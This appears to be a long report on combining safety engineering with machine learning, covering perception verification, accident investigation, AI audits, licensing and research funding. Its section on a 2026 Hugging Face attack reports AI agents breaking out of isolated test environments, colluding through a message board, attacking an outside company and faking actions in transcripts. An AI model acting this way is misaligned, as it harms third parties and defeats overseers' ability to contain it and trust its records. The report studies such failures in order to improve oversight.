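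A separate detector checks whether the robot is still within its operational design domain. The engineers define the limits, and the researchers collect examples of every way to cross them. A learned detector will make mistakes too, so it makes sense to use simpler devices where possible. A light meter can detect when the factory is too dark, though recognising dust on the lens may take a trained model. The alarm threshold is also hard to set. At 10 images a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 36 false alarms an hour, and a manager might well switch the detector off.

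In the implementation phase, machine learning researchers train the model and calibrate its probabilities. They can set a larger training penalty for errors that could cause more harm, such as missing a kneeling worker, but they need the engineers' estimates of severity to do so. A larger penalty also can't make up for a shortage of images.

An independent team then tests the system, as in traditional safety engineering, but here the team has to write its own data requirements and collect its own images. If it reused the developers' images, its tests would contain the same coincidences, such as the orange vests. It should also film many workers on separate occasions, since images of the same person are closely related. The committee adds that if several teams write requirements independently and largely agree, that is a good sign the requirements are valid, though separate teams can overlook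 the same things.

### What Dietterich proposes

Thomas Dietterich sat on the committee, so his 2025 talks extend its ideas and aren't independent support for them. He complains that researchers in his own field, machine learning, collect as much data as they can find, often gathered for some other purpose, so nothing ensures that the data covers the conditions in which the machine will operate.

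Dietterich therefore wants teams to collect data deliberately, scenario by scenario, and to search most thoroughly where the risk is greatest. One of his examples is AdvSim, a program that takes a recorded traffic scene and changes how the other vehicles move, within physical limits, to make a simulated self-driving system perform as badly as possible. Collisions became almost five times as common. When the researchers added the new scenes to the training data, collisions fell to 17.7% of cases. That rate is still high, although these scenes are much more dangerous than normal driving, and Dietterich says it isn't known how much repeating the process would help.

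His second proposal is a check on how the model behaves between its training examples. Take two neighbouring examples, x₁ and x₂, and let α run from 0 to 1, so that αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ moves along the line between them. The check finds the largest distance between the model f and a straight line joining its two outputs:

gap = max over α of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

Suppose the camera system's model gives a probability of 0.98 that a worker is present when the light level is 200 lux, and 0.96 at 400 lux. A straight line between these two points gives 0.97 at 300 lux. If the model gives 0.40 there, the largest gap between the model and the line is at least 0.57. The team would photograph the same worker at 300 lux, retrain the model with the new image, and repeat the process until it found no more large gaps.

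This works only if the line runs through realistic situations. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure that no camera would produce. Dietterich therefore wants to vary meaningful quantities, such as the light level or a person's position, which requires a realistic simulator. He also warns that the existing method for calculating the gap may not scale. A small gap shows that the model is smooth, but sometimes the correct answer should change abruptly, as when a worker steps within the arm's reach. The check also can't detect a mistake that the model makes at both ends of the line.

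Another problem with deliberate sampling is that the test results no longer show how often the system would fail in normal use. To correct for this, Dietterich proposes weighting each simulated failure by how common the situation is in real use relative to how common it is in the simulations. If workers kneel beside the arm in 1 of every 1,000 real situations but in half of the simulations, each failure there counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. In a test of runway-detection software, a method of this kind found failures in 57.2% of the cases it tried, compared with 0.6% for random sampling. After weighting, it estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, which agrees with the random sample. The method needs far fewer simulations to study rare failures, but someone still has to know how often each situation occurs. A factory can measure this for kneeling workers, but not for situations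 that nobody has thought of.

The most radical proposal is to treat a design as never finished. Dietterich describes the design process as one path through a space of possible designs, and wants companies to keep the means of designing "on standby" so that they can take a different path when conditions change. In the factory, the company would keep the simulator, the training data and people who know how to use them. It would also count anomalies and near misses, because both can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone.

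Some near misses are hard to count. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car's records show that it kept its distance. To recognise the near miss, software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't jumped. Dietterich says AI still needs methods for this.

A certifier may not like a design that keeps changing. Evidence from testing applies to one version of a model, and retraining it to recognise a new forklift could make it worse at detecting kneeling workers. The independent team would have to repeat its tests for every scenario after each update. Dietterich asks which repairs an AI system could safely make by itself. One of his candidates is adding a new danger zone to the program that plans the robot's path. This seems a sensible place to start, because it restricts where the arm can go and leaves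 the tested camera model unchanged.

### How much can anyone prove about a neural network?

Verification tools try to prove what a network does with every input in a stated range, such as all images that differ only slightly from a photograph, whereas a test shows what it does with one input.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of the difficulty. Two inputs can each range from −1 to 1. One unit of the network adds them, and another subtracts the second from the first, so each unit's result lies between −2 and 2. The output is the sum of the two results. A quick method that treats the units as unrelated gives an output range of −4 to 4. But the second input cancels out, so the output is twice the first input and lies between −2 and 2. If the safe limit were 3, the network would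 be safe, but the quick method couldn't prove it.

Better tools keep track of how the units are related. If that isn't enough, they split the range into smaller pieces and check each one. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network, and no known method always avoids this. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin almost halved peak memory by splitting the calculation between two processors, but the bounds became much looser in deeper networks. Another way of dividing the work kept the bounds exact and reduced memory use by 34–39%.

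Based on a 2023 competition, the National Academies committee judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results for 13 ranked tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The best tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the stated property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

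A success rate of 94% sounds as if the problem is nearly solved, but it depends on which problems people submit. Almost a third came from one set whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Competitors also vote on which sets go into the main track, although some sets leave out the easiest cases, which pushes the rate down. The properties show more clearly how far the tools have come:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
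| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice to the pilot is acceptable across stated ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1 part in 255 |
| Robot camera, indoors | 466,000–7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as 0.01 millimetres |
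| VGGNet-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The aircraft network is the most useful to a safety engineer, because its inputs are physical quantities and the properties resemble safety requirements. The robot camera is the closest to the factory example, but the proof covers a movement of only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a factory wall probably moves further than that when a lorry drives past. The transformers are miniature, and the competition's object detector takes images only 52 pixels wide. The committee's judgement therefore still seems right for perception, although the tools can now accept some fairly large networks.

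Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and were trained so that tools could prove their answers stable. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 parts in 255 was right 83.5% of the time, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of its answers were both right and stable. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An engineer might reasonably prefer to use a more accurate network without a proof and add a pressure mat.

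Verification tools can also be wrong. In one competition, the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers listed no errors for the tool in second place, which two researchers built in two months, mostly by having Claude Opus 4.8 write it. A certifier would still want more evidence than one competition result. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

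The committee points out that small changes to pixels are often the wrong thing to verify. Rain or a new uniform changes an image far more. One remedy is to train a second network to generate realistic changes and then verify the two networks together. The competition includes a set of such problems, in which the generator slants handwritten digits. The proof covers only the changes the generator can produce, so an engineer who wanted to use this method for rain would first need evidence that the generated rain resembles real rain.

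### Explanations and run-time monitors

Interpretability tools show what a model's answer was based on. Some highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer, and others identify the most influential training examples. The National Academies committee describes them as debuggers for data that, like other debuggers, take a lot of human work.

Images that highlight what influenced a model's output are most useful for suggesting what to test. If the highlighted area is usually a worker's chest, the model may be detecting the vest or the shape of the body, and the image alone doesn't show which. The team can edit the vests out of the test images and see how many more people the model misses. Unlike the highlighted image, this test produces an error rate that an engineer can put in a safety case.

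Run-time monitors, including the novelty and domain detectors, work while the machine is in use. They don't require anyone to foresee each failure in detail, and the machine can slow down or stop when a monitor raises an alarm. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large images couldn't even reliably flag random noise as abnormal. Dietterich now considers the methods mature and credits major improvements to large vision models trained on as many kinds of image as possible. Such a model's training data may not include a one-wheeled electric skateboard, but the model probably has the features to distinguish one from everything in that data. He adds that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

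Monitors seem the most useful of these tools for a factory robot today, because engineers already know how to design a safe stop for one. A safe stop is harder to design for a car on a motorway, where stopping suddenly can cause a crash.

### Do the tools carry over to general-purpose models?

Most of these methods start from a list of operating conditions, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) adds that the technology changes often, which alters both what such systems can do and what harm they could cause.

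The number of possible inputs makes language models difficult to verify. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tool that can only observe a model's answers may, in the worst case, have to try every input to be sure that a property always holds. It concludes that practical verification needs a restricted set of inputs with a known structure. The inputs to a warehouse robot that accepts only commands of the form "move this box to that shelf" might qualify. The National Academies committee also considers it infeasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for language models.

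A small filter placed in front of a language model is easier to verify than the model itself. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate many rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and test whether the tools can prove that the filter gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, and someone trying to get past the filter will look for those.

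### What nobody can check in advance

The hardest problem for the revised V-model is testing the novelty detector. The independent team can hold back some unusual objects, such as a drone, a dog and a person in a costume, and measure how many the detector flags. It can also plot a learning curve and estimate how well the detector will do on other objects. But the estimate is valid only if the test objects are representative of the novel objects the system meets later, and the National Academies committee says that nobody can test this before deployment. For example, the results for drones and dogs may be of little use if the first new object is a worker carrying a large mirror.

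The committee also concludes that learned components must be redesigned to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. This is hard to reconcile with its point about novelty, because in an open world those conditions include objects that nobody has listed. A more realistic goal is to verify accuracy in each scenario in the catalogue and protect people in all other scenarios by other means. The factory can put a fence around the robot and cut the power when someone opens the gate, so that fewer unexpected objects come into the camera's view and the arm is still when one does. Nobody can fence off a public road, so a self-driving car has to rely much more on a detector whose most important assumption remains untested until the car is in use.

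## How does each field learn from accidents, and who answers for them?

When nobody can check an assumption before a system is in use, an accident may be the first sign that it was wrong. Engineers have institutions that investigate accidents, share the lessons and discipline the people responsible, while AI developers have only begun to build theirs.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed onto a crowded lobby during a dance, killing 114 people.

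One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original design, each steel rod ran from the ceiling through a beam in the upper walkway to a beam in the lower one, and a nut under each beam held it up. This would have required a screw thread along much of the rod. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower.

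Suppose each walkway puts 90 kN on each set of rods:

| | One continuous rod | Two rods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load on the rod at the ceiling | 180 kN | 180 kN |
| Load on the nut under the upper beam | 90 kN | 180 kN |

With one rod, the lower walkway's weight goes up the rod to the ceiling. With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the upper walkway's beam, so the nut under that beam has to hold up both walkways. The load on the ceiling rod is the same in both designs, so an engineer who checked only the rods would have seen no difference.

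The National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, investigated and found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load cut this to about 30%.

The structural engineers had never calculated the strength of the connection. They later argued that this was customarily the fabricator's job, but their firm had put its seal on the fabricator's drawings. After part of the atrium roof fell during construction in 1979, the firm promised to recheck the steelwork, but it still missed the walkways.

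Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, but Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, the engineer responsible for the structural design, and Daniel Duncan, who managed the project under him. An appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. The American Society of Civil Engineers later took the position that the structural engineer is responsible for the whole design, including details that someone else draws. Under the US steel industry's code of practice, the engineer is now expected to state who will design each connection and to review the result.

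### Investigators who don't punish

The laboratory explained why the steel broke, but it did not decide who should lose a licence. Aviation also separates explaining an accident from assigning blame for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, can't fine anyone, and courts can't use its finding of probable cause in a lawsuit for damages. People therefore have less reason to hide things from its investigators.

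The NTSB is also independent of the regulator, the FAA, so it can blame the FAA for accidents. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, and 67 people died. The board concluded that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The FAA had also failed to review data and act on recommendations to move the helicopters. Its records contained more than 15,000 cases of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other there in just over three years.

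But the board can only recommend changes. It had been recommending since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions of nearby aircraft, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that the board's chair told senators a bill requiring such equipment would have prevented the collision. The Senate passed that bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short in the House. The House then passed its own bill, and in July 2026 the two chambers were still negotiating.

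Confidential reporting is meant to catch problems before anyone dies. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of such mistakes and published them without names. The FAA generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

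Engineers then write the lessons into design codes. In 1968, a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a London tower block, brought down a whole corner of the building. Britain changed its regulations so that losing one support in a tall building wouldn't cause a collapse out of proportion to the original damage. Later designers had to follow the rule whether or not they had heard of Ronan Point.

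### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested what the AI industry had instead of these institutions. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

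METR had just published its own proposal for how such investigations should work. It wanted outside researchers to lead them or review them in depth. These researchers would be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also examine whether the developer's planned fixes dealt with the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

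Two METR researchers and one from Redwood got some of this, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the message board. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice because the data was incomplete. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

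The investigation had substantial restrictions. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. They did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigation also left out earlier message boards that agents had used during training since May, and intrusions into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

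They also had two problems that an air accident investigator rarely faces. First, the agents had tampered with the evidence by faking actions in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in obvious small tests, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler cases. Second, there was far too much to read. If the transcripts averaged 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years. The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, to review them, but found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

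A board like the NTSB would have had much more power:

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to investigate | OpenAI's invitation | Federal law |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Whatever the board considers relevant |
| Evidence | What OpenAI supplied, sometimes on request | Wreckage, records and testimony, by subpoena if necessary |
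| Time | Six days on site | Usually a year or more |
| Control over the report | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The board decides what caused the accident |

A board with these powers could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the unreleased model and let investigators run it in isolation. The board would still have needed AI to read the transcripts, but it could have compared results from several companies' models.

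### What the August reports left unchecked

OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In its report, OpenAI admitted that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and had failed to act on others (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, guardrails that the company already used in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The report also includes a plan to centralise the company's response to incidents.

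Other developers could learn most from these findings, but they come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the company's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit. It is as if the National Bureau of Standards had described how the walkways fell but left the hotel's engineers to explain why nobody had checked the connection.

In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the report wasn't independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse the investigators access next time. Others pointed out that it was much better than having only the company's account. Both points are fair. The investigators disclosed the restrictions and said that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, which makes their findings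 about the agents credible. But a company that disliked the result could choose not to invite anyone next time.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in November 2026, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would look for the root causes of incidents and recommend improvements, but could not enforce them or assign liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would publish its criteria for choosing incidents and need a majority vote to open an investigation.

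The new board would resemble the NTSB, except that it would belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend the systems that attackers target. The board might have to criticise CISA, as the NTSB criticised the FAA. It may also be easy to close. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, dismissed every member of an earlier board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in January 2025.

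### Incidents that nobody outside hears about

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems in use, is the closest thing AI has to a shared accident record. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, compared 874 of its incidents with the concerns of developers who build software on existing models. They interviewed 16 developers and surveyed 86. Most of the developers were well aware of what could go wrong, but their precautions were often inadequate in the early stages, including when they chose a model. The developers blamed a lack of concrete guidance. Knowing about past failures isn't enough unless someone turns them into rules or checklists, as engineers do with design codes.

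The database also depends on someone outside the developer noticing a problem, so it probably leaves out near misses that happen inside a laboratory. In a report published in May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the study. Companies will therefore share such information with an outsider they trust, but these four did so for a single report. A permanent system like NASA's would let an engineer at one company warn the others about a weak test environment without naming their employer.

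Mandatory reporting could cover more companies, provided the law defines an incident broadly enough. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, would require developers to report certain incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to third parties. The attack began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

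### Who audits the developers?

The National Academies committee wants to rely less on investigating accidents. It argues that manufacturers should show that a system with learned components is safe enough before people use it widely. For general-purpose models, the main similar proposal is an audit, in which outsiders regularly check a developer's models and safety procedures.

Audits are voluntary at the federal level. In September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition had asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, in a letter published by the advocacy group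 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, since OpenAI could decide which questions to leave out.

Illinois's SB 315 covers audits of frontier developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of auditors. A registry identifies auditors and can give people a place to report misconduct, but being listed doesn't show that an auditor is competent. The future of state rules is uncertain. One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties, though a co-sponsor has since proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection.

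Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a federal bill that Anthropic has drafted. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, review each large developer regularly, and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The evaluators would therefore have a duty to the government as well as to the company, unlike METR and Redwood. But the Hugging Face attack caused no harm on that scale, so the government might have struggled to stop a similar model under this bill.

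An audit team needs skills in machine learning, safety engineering and network security. Machine learning researchers can tell whether a model has recognised a test, but they may never have examined a safety case. Safety engineers, who can ask who is responsible for each safeguard, may not know how to measure a model's behaviour. The Hugging Face attack also required knowledge of network security. Registration could require evidence of each skill, such as earlier audits that another team had checked. Some work also needs security clearance. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

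Auditors also need to be able to deliver bad news. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this incentive by assigning auditors and collecting their fees from developers.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

Gillum and Duncan could lose their licences because the law made them personally responsible for the drawings they sealed. At an AI company, a manager can dismiss someone for approving an unsafe test, but no licensing board can stop that person from doing the same job elsewhere.

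Most US states don't require an engineering licence to design products for a manufacturer, so an unlicensed engineer can design part of a car or aircraft. If AI laws copied this exemption, they wouldn't cover most of the people who build frontier models. Debates about AI also cover licensing products, which is different from licensing people. According to MeriTalk, Trump's executive order of June 2026 states that its voluntary testing framework doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of models.

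The US has already tried licensing software engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the country's licensing exams, introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and ended it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The low number shows that few software engineers needed a licence for their work, but it doesn't show whether a licence would have made their software safer.

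A stronger argument against licensing than low demand is that the profession must first agree on how to do the job safely, because the public takes a licence to mean that its holder knows how. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the idea was premature. AI is a harder case because nobody knows how to guarantee that a large model will behave well. An exam written in 2024 might have included little about agents that cooperate to cheat on a test. A licence could give the public false confidence and keep out capable researchers who haven't taken the exam.

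Engineers adopted safety codes before their knowledge was settled, and revised them as they learned more. In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state introduced boiler rules two years later, and mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915. Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people, most of them children.

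The history supports acting early, but those engineers could calculate the stress in a boiler's shell and rely on the same calculation the following year. Nobody can yet write an equivalent rule for a model's behaviour. However, much of what went wrong at OpenAI had little to do with that gap. Engineers already know how to isolate a network, keep logs where the system under test can't change them, and follow up warnings. Calculating the strength of the Hyatt Regency connection required no new science either.

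A licence could therefore start with the people who approve dangerous tests, rather than everyone who trains a model. They would have to pass an exam on containment, monitoring and incident response, and sign a statement that the safeguards were in place. They could lose the licence if they hadn't checked. Students and most researchers would not need a licence. In a related suggestion, the National Academies committee wants bodies like the boards that review experiments on people to examine plans for using machine learning in safety-critical physical systems. Researchers who work with human subjects already have to complete training in how to protect them.

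A single signature may not mean much when hundreds of people contribute to a model and managers are pressing for results. The signer would need the authority to stop the test, and legal protection for using that authority. Fear of losing a licence could also discourage people from reporting mistakes. Aviation deals with this by protecting pilots who promptly report unintentional violations, but not those who commit crimes. An AI licensing board could similarly let engineers keep their licences when they report a gap in a test environment, while reserving the power to revoke the licence of anyone who knew about the gap and signed anyway.

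## What keeps the two fields from working together?

A team that audits an AI developer needs both safety engineers and machine learning researchers, but few people have practice combining the two kinds of expertise. People who want more joint work blame a shortage of money, career incentives, narrow training, closed models, the pace of AI development and mutual distrust.

Researchers have measured some of these obstacles, people involved have reported others from experience, and the rest are only asserted. The measurements of funding, publication and citations come from studies of science in general. Nobody appears to have tested how much any obstacle keeps computer scientists and engineers from working together.

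| Obstacle | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it separates these two fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funders reject more joint proposals | Measured, but not under every review system | Asserted |
| Journals reject more joint papers | Measured in physical science, where the effect is small | Asserted |
| Universities undervalue joint work | Slower citations measured, effect on tenure asserted | Asserted |
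| Neither degree teaches the other field | Reported | Reported |
| Outsiders can't inspect the leading models | Reported | Asserted |
| Models change faster than standards | Measured | Asserted |
| Each side doubts the other's methods | Reported | Reported |

### Research money

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) tested the common belief that projects spanning several fields are harder to fund. It used data on all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years, including the rejected ones, which most studies have no data on.

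Applicants chose from 1,238 research fields and gave each chosen field a percentage. Bromham and colleagues turned these choices into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between very different fields. They took the formula from biology, where it measures the diversity of species in an area. A project that joins biology and art scores higher than one that joins biochemistry and genetics. The curve that best fitted the results was:

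chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

Proposals had an estimated 20.5% chance of success at an interdisciplinarity score of 0, 17.4% at 0.5 and 14.7% at 1, so the most interdisciplinary were about 28% less likely to succeed than the narrowest. The pattern appeared in nearly every field and remained when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the type of university and the number of investigators. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so the lower success rate was linked to mixing subjects, not to working with other people.

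The cause isn't clear from the data. Reviewers may misjudge joint proposals, or the proposals may be weaker because it takes time to learn to work with another field. *Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* (2014) reports a similar pattern at the European Research Council, where interdisciplinary applications did worse in each of the first four years of two grant schemes.

Later research suggests that the way funders organise their reviews affects how interdisciplinary proposals fare. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied 1,928 proposals to a European programme that doesn't use a separate panel for each discipline. They found no significant penalty for interdisciplinary proposals and no sign that reviewers were protecting their own disciplines. The Australian and European programmes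 also differ in other ways, so panels may not fully explain the different results.

In *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) observed grant panels and interviewed their members. Members tended to assess only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and to judge it by the standards of their own field, and the panel's discussion could make this worse. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, adds that a specialist may not be able to judge how a project plans to combine its fields. For example, a machine learning panel might dismiss a hazard analysis as paperwork, while an engineering panel might not notice that the proposed model is out of date.

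Researchers who persist with interdisciplinary work may win more funding in the long run. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) examined 44,419 British grants and matched 709 researchers who had won money from more than one research council with 709 similar researchers who had stayed with one. Over the next eight years, the first group won more grants and more money. But the data left out rejected proposals, so the first group may simply have applied more often. Britain also funds engineering and computer science mainly through the same council, so a joint project on AI safety might not have counted as interdisciplinary in this study.

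Projects that involve two funding bodies can be slow to start. *Anthroengineering*, a paper on combining engineering with anthropology, reports that British funding councils often take months to answer a question about a proposal that falls between their remits.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds engineering and computing through separate directorates, and both have lost funding. Widder (2026) calculates in *IMHO*, a commentary on NSF's budget, that the engineering directorate received 17% less in the 2026 fiscal year than in 2024, although NSF's total for research was the same. Congress had said that no directorate should drop more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six of the traditional ones did, including computing. By late June, NSF had made about half as many awards as at the same point a year earlier.

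NSF has also abolished the 37 divisions within these directorates, most of them organized by discipline, and replaced them with broader sections. If disciplinary panels are part of the problem, this could eventually help joint proposals, but the change coincides with a sharp drop in awards.

NSF's next budget could be smaller still. President Trump asked Congress to cut it by 55% for 2027, from $8.8 billion to just under $4 billion (CC Daily, *Washington Watch*, 2026). Congress had rejected most of the previous year's proposed cuts, and a House subcommittee approved a cut of 20%. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the same bill would reduce the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes guidance on AI risk, from $1.85 billion to $1.3 billion. About 70% of that reduction is in projects chosen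 by individual members of Congress. Excluding those projects, the cut is about 14%.

These figures don't show what has happened to joint work on AI safety, but managers may protect their own discipline first when money is short. *Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* describes department heads and programme managers who will support interdisciplinary work only if it takes nothing away from the discipline they run.

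### Publishing and promotion

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, which usually decide on a paper within a few months. Safety engineers rely more on journals and on standards committees, which can take years to agree on a document. The National Academies committee wants conferences that bring the two groups together, and says a few newer ones, such as the Conference on Robot Learning, already help.

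A joint paper also needs reviewers who understand both halves, and editors may struggle to find them. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, measured how such papers fare. They studied 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals from a publisher of physical science, including many that the journals rejected. Software labelled each title and abstract with broad fields, such as biology or engineering, and the researchers calculated how interdisciplinary the topic was. For a paper that covers two fields in shares p and 1 − p, their formula becomes:

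score = 2p(1 − p)(1 − s)

Here s is the similarity between the two fields, from 0 to 1. If s is 0.4 for computer science and engineering, a paper split evenly between them scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, while a paper in a single field scores 0. In the data, the chance of acceptance was 1.2 percentage points lower for each increase of about 0.2 in the score, so the evenly split paper's chance would be just under 2 points lower than the single-field paper's.

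Papers that cited work from a wider range of fields were more likely to be accepted, which largely offset the penalty for an interdisciplinary topic. At journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary or listed under several subjects, papers with interdisciplinary topics and papers with wide-ranging citations both did better than average. Xiang and colleagues concluded that fear of rejection shouldn't put researchers off interdisciplinary work. Their sample left out rejected papers that were never published elsewhere, so it may understate the penalty. The results may also differ at machine learning conferences.

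The effect on careers could be more serious. Sun and colleagues compared 958 pairs of researchers and found that those with grants from several councils published about as many papers as their counterparts but received fewer citations in the first five years. This could hurt a junior researcher whose university considers citations when offering permanent jobs. However, Sun and colleagues also mention evidence that a varied research record may help people get tenure later.

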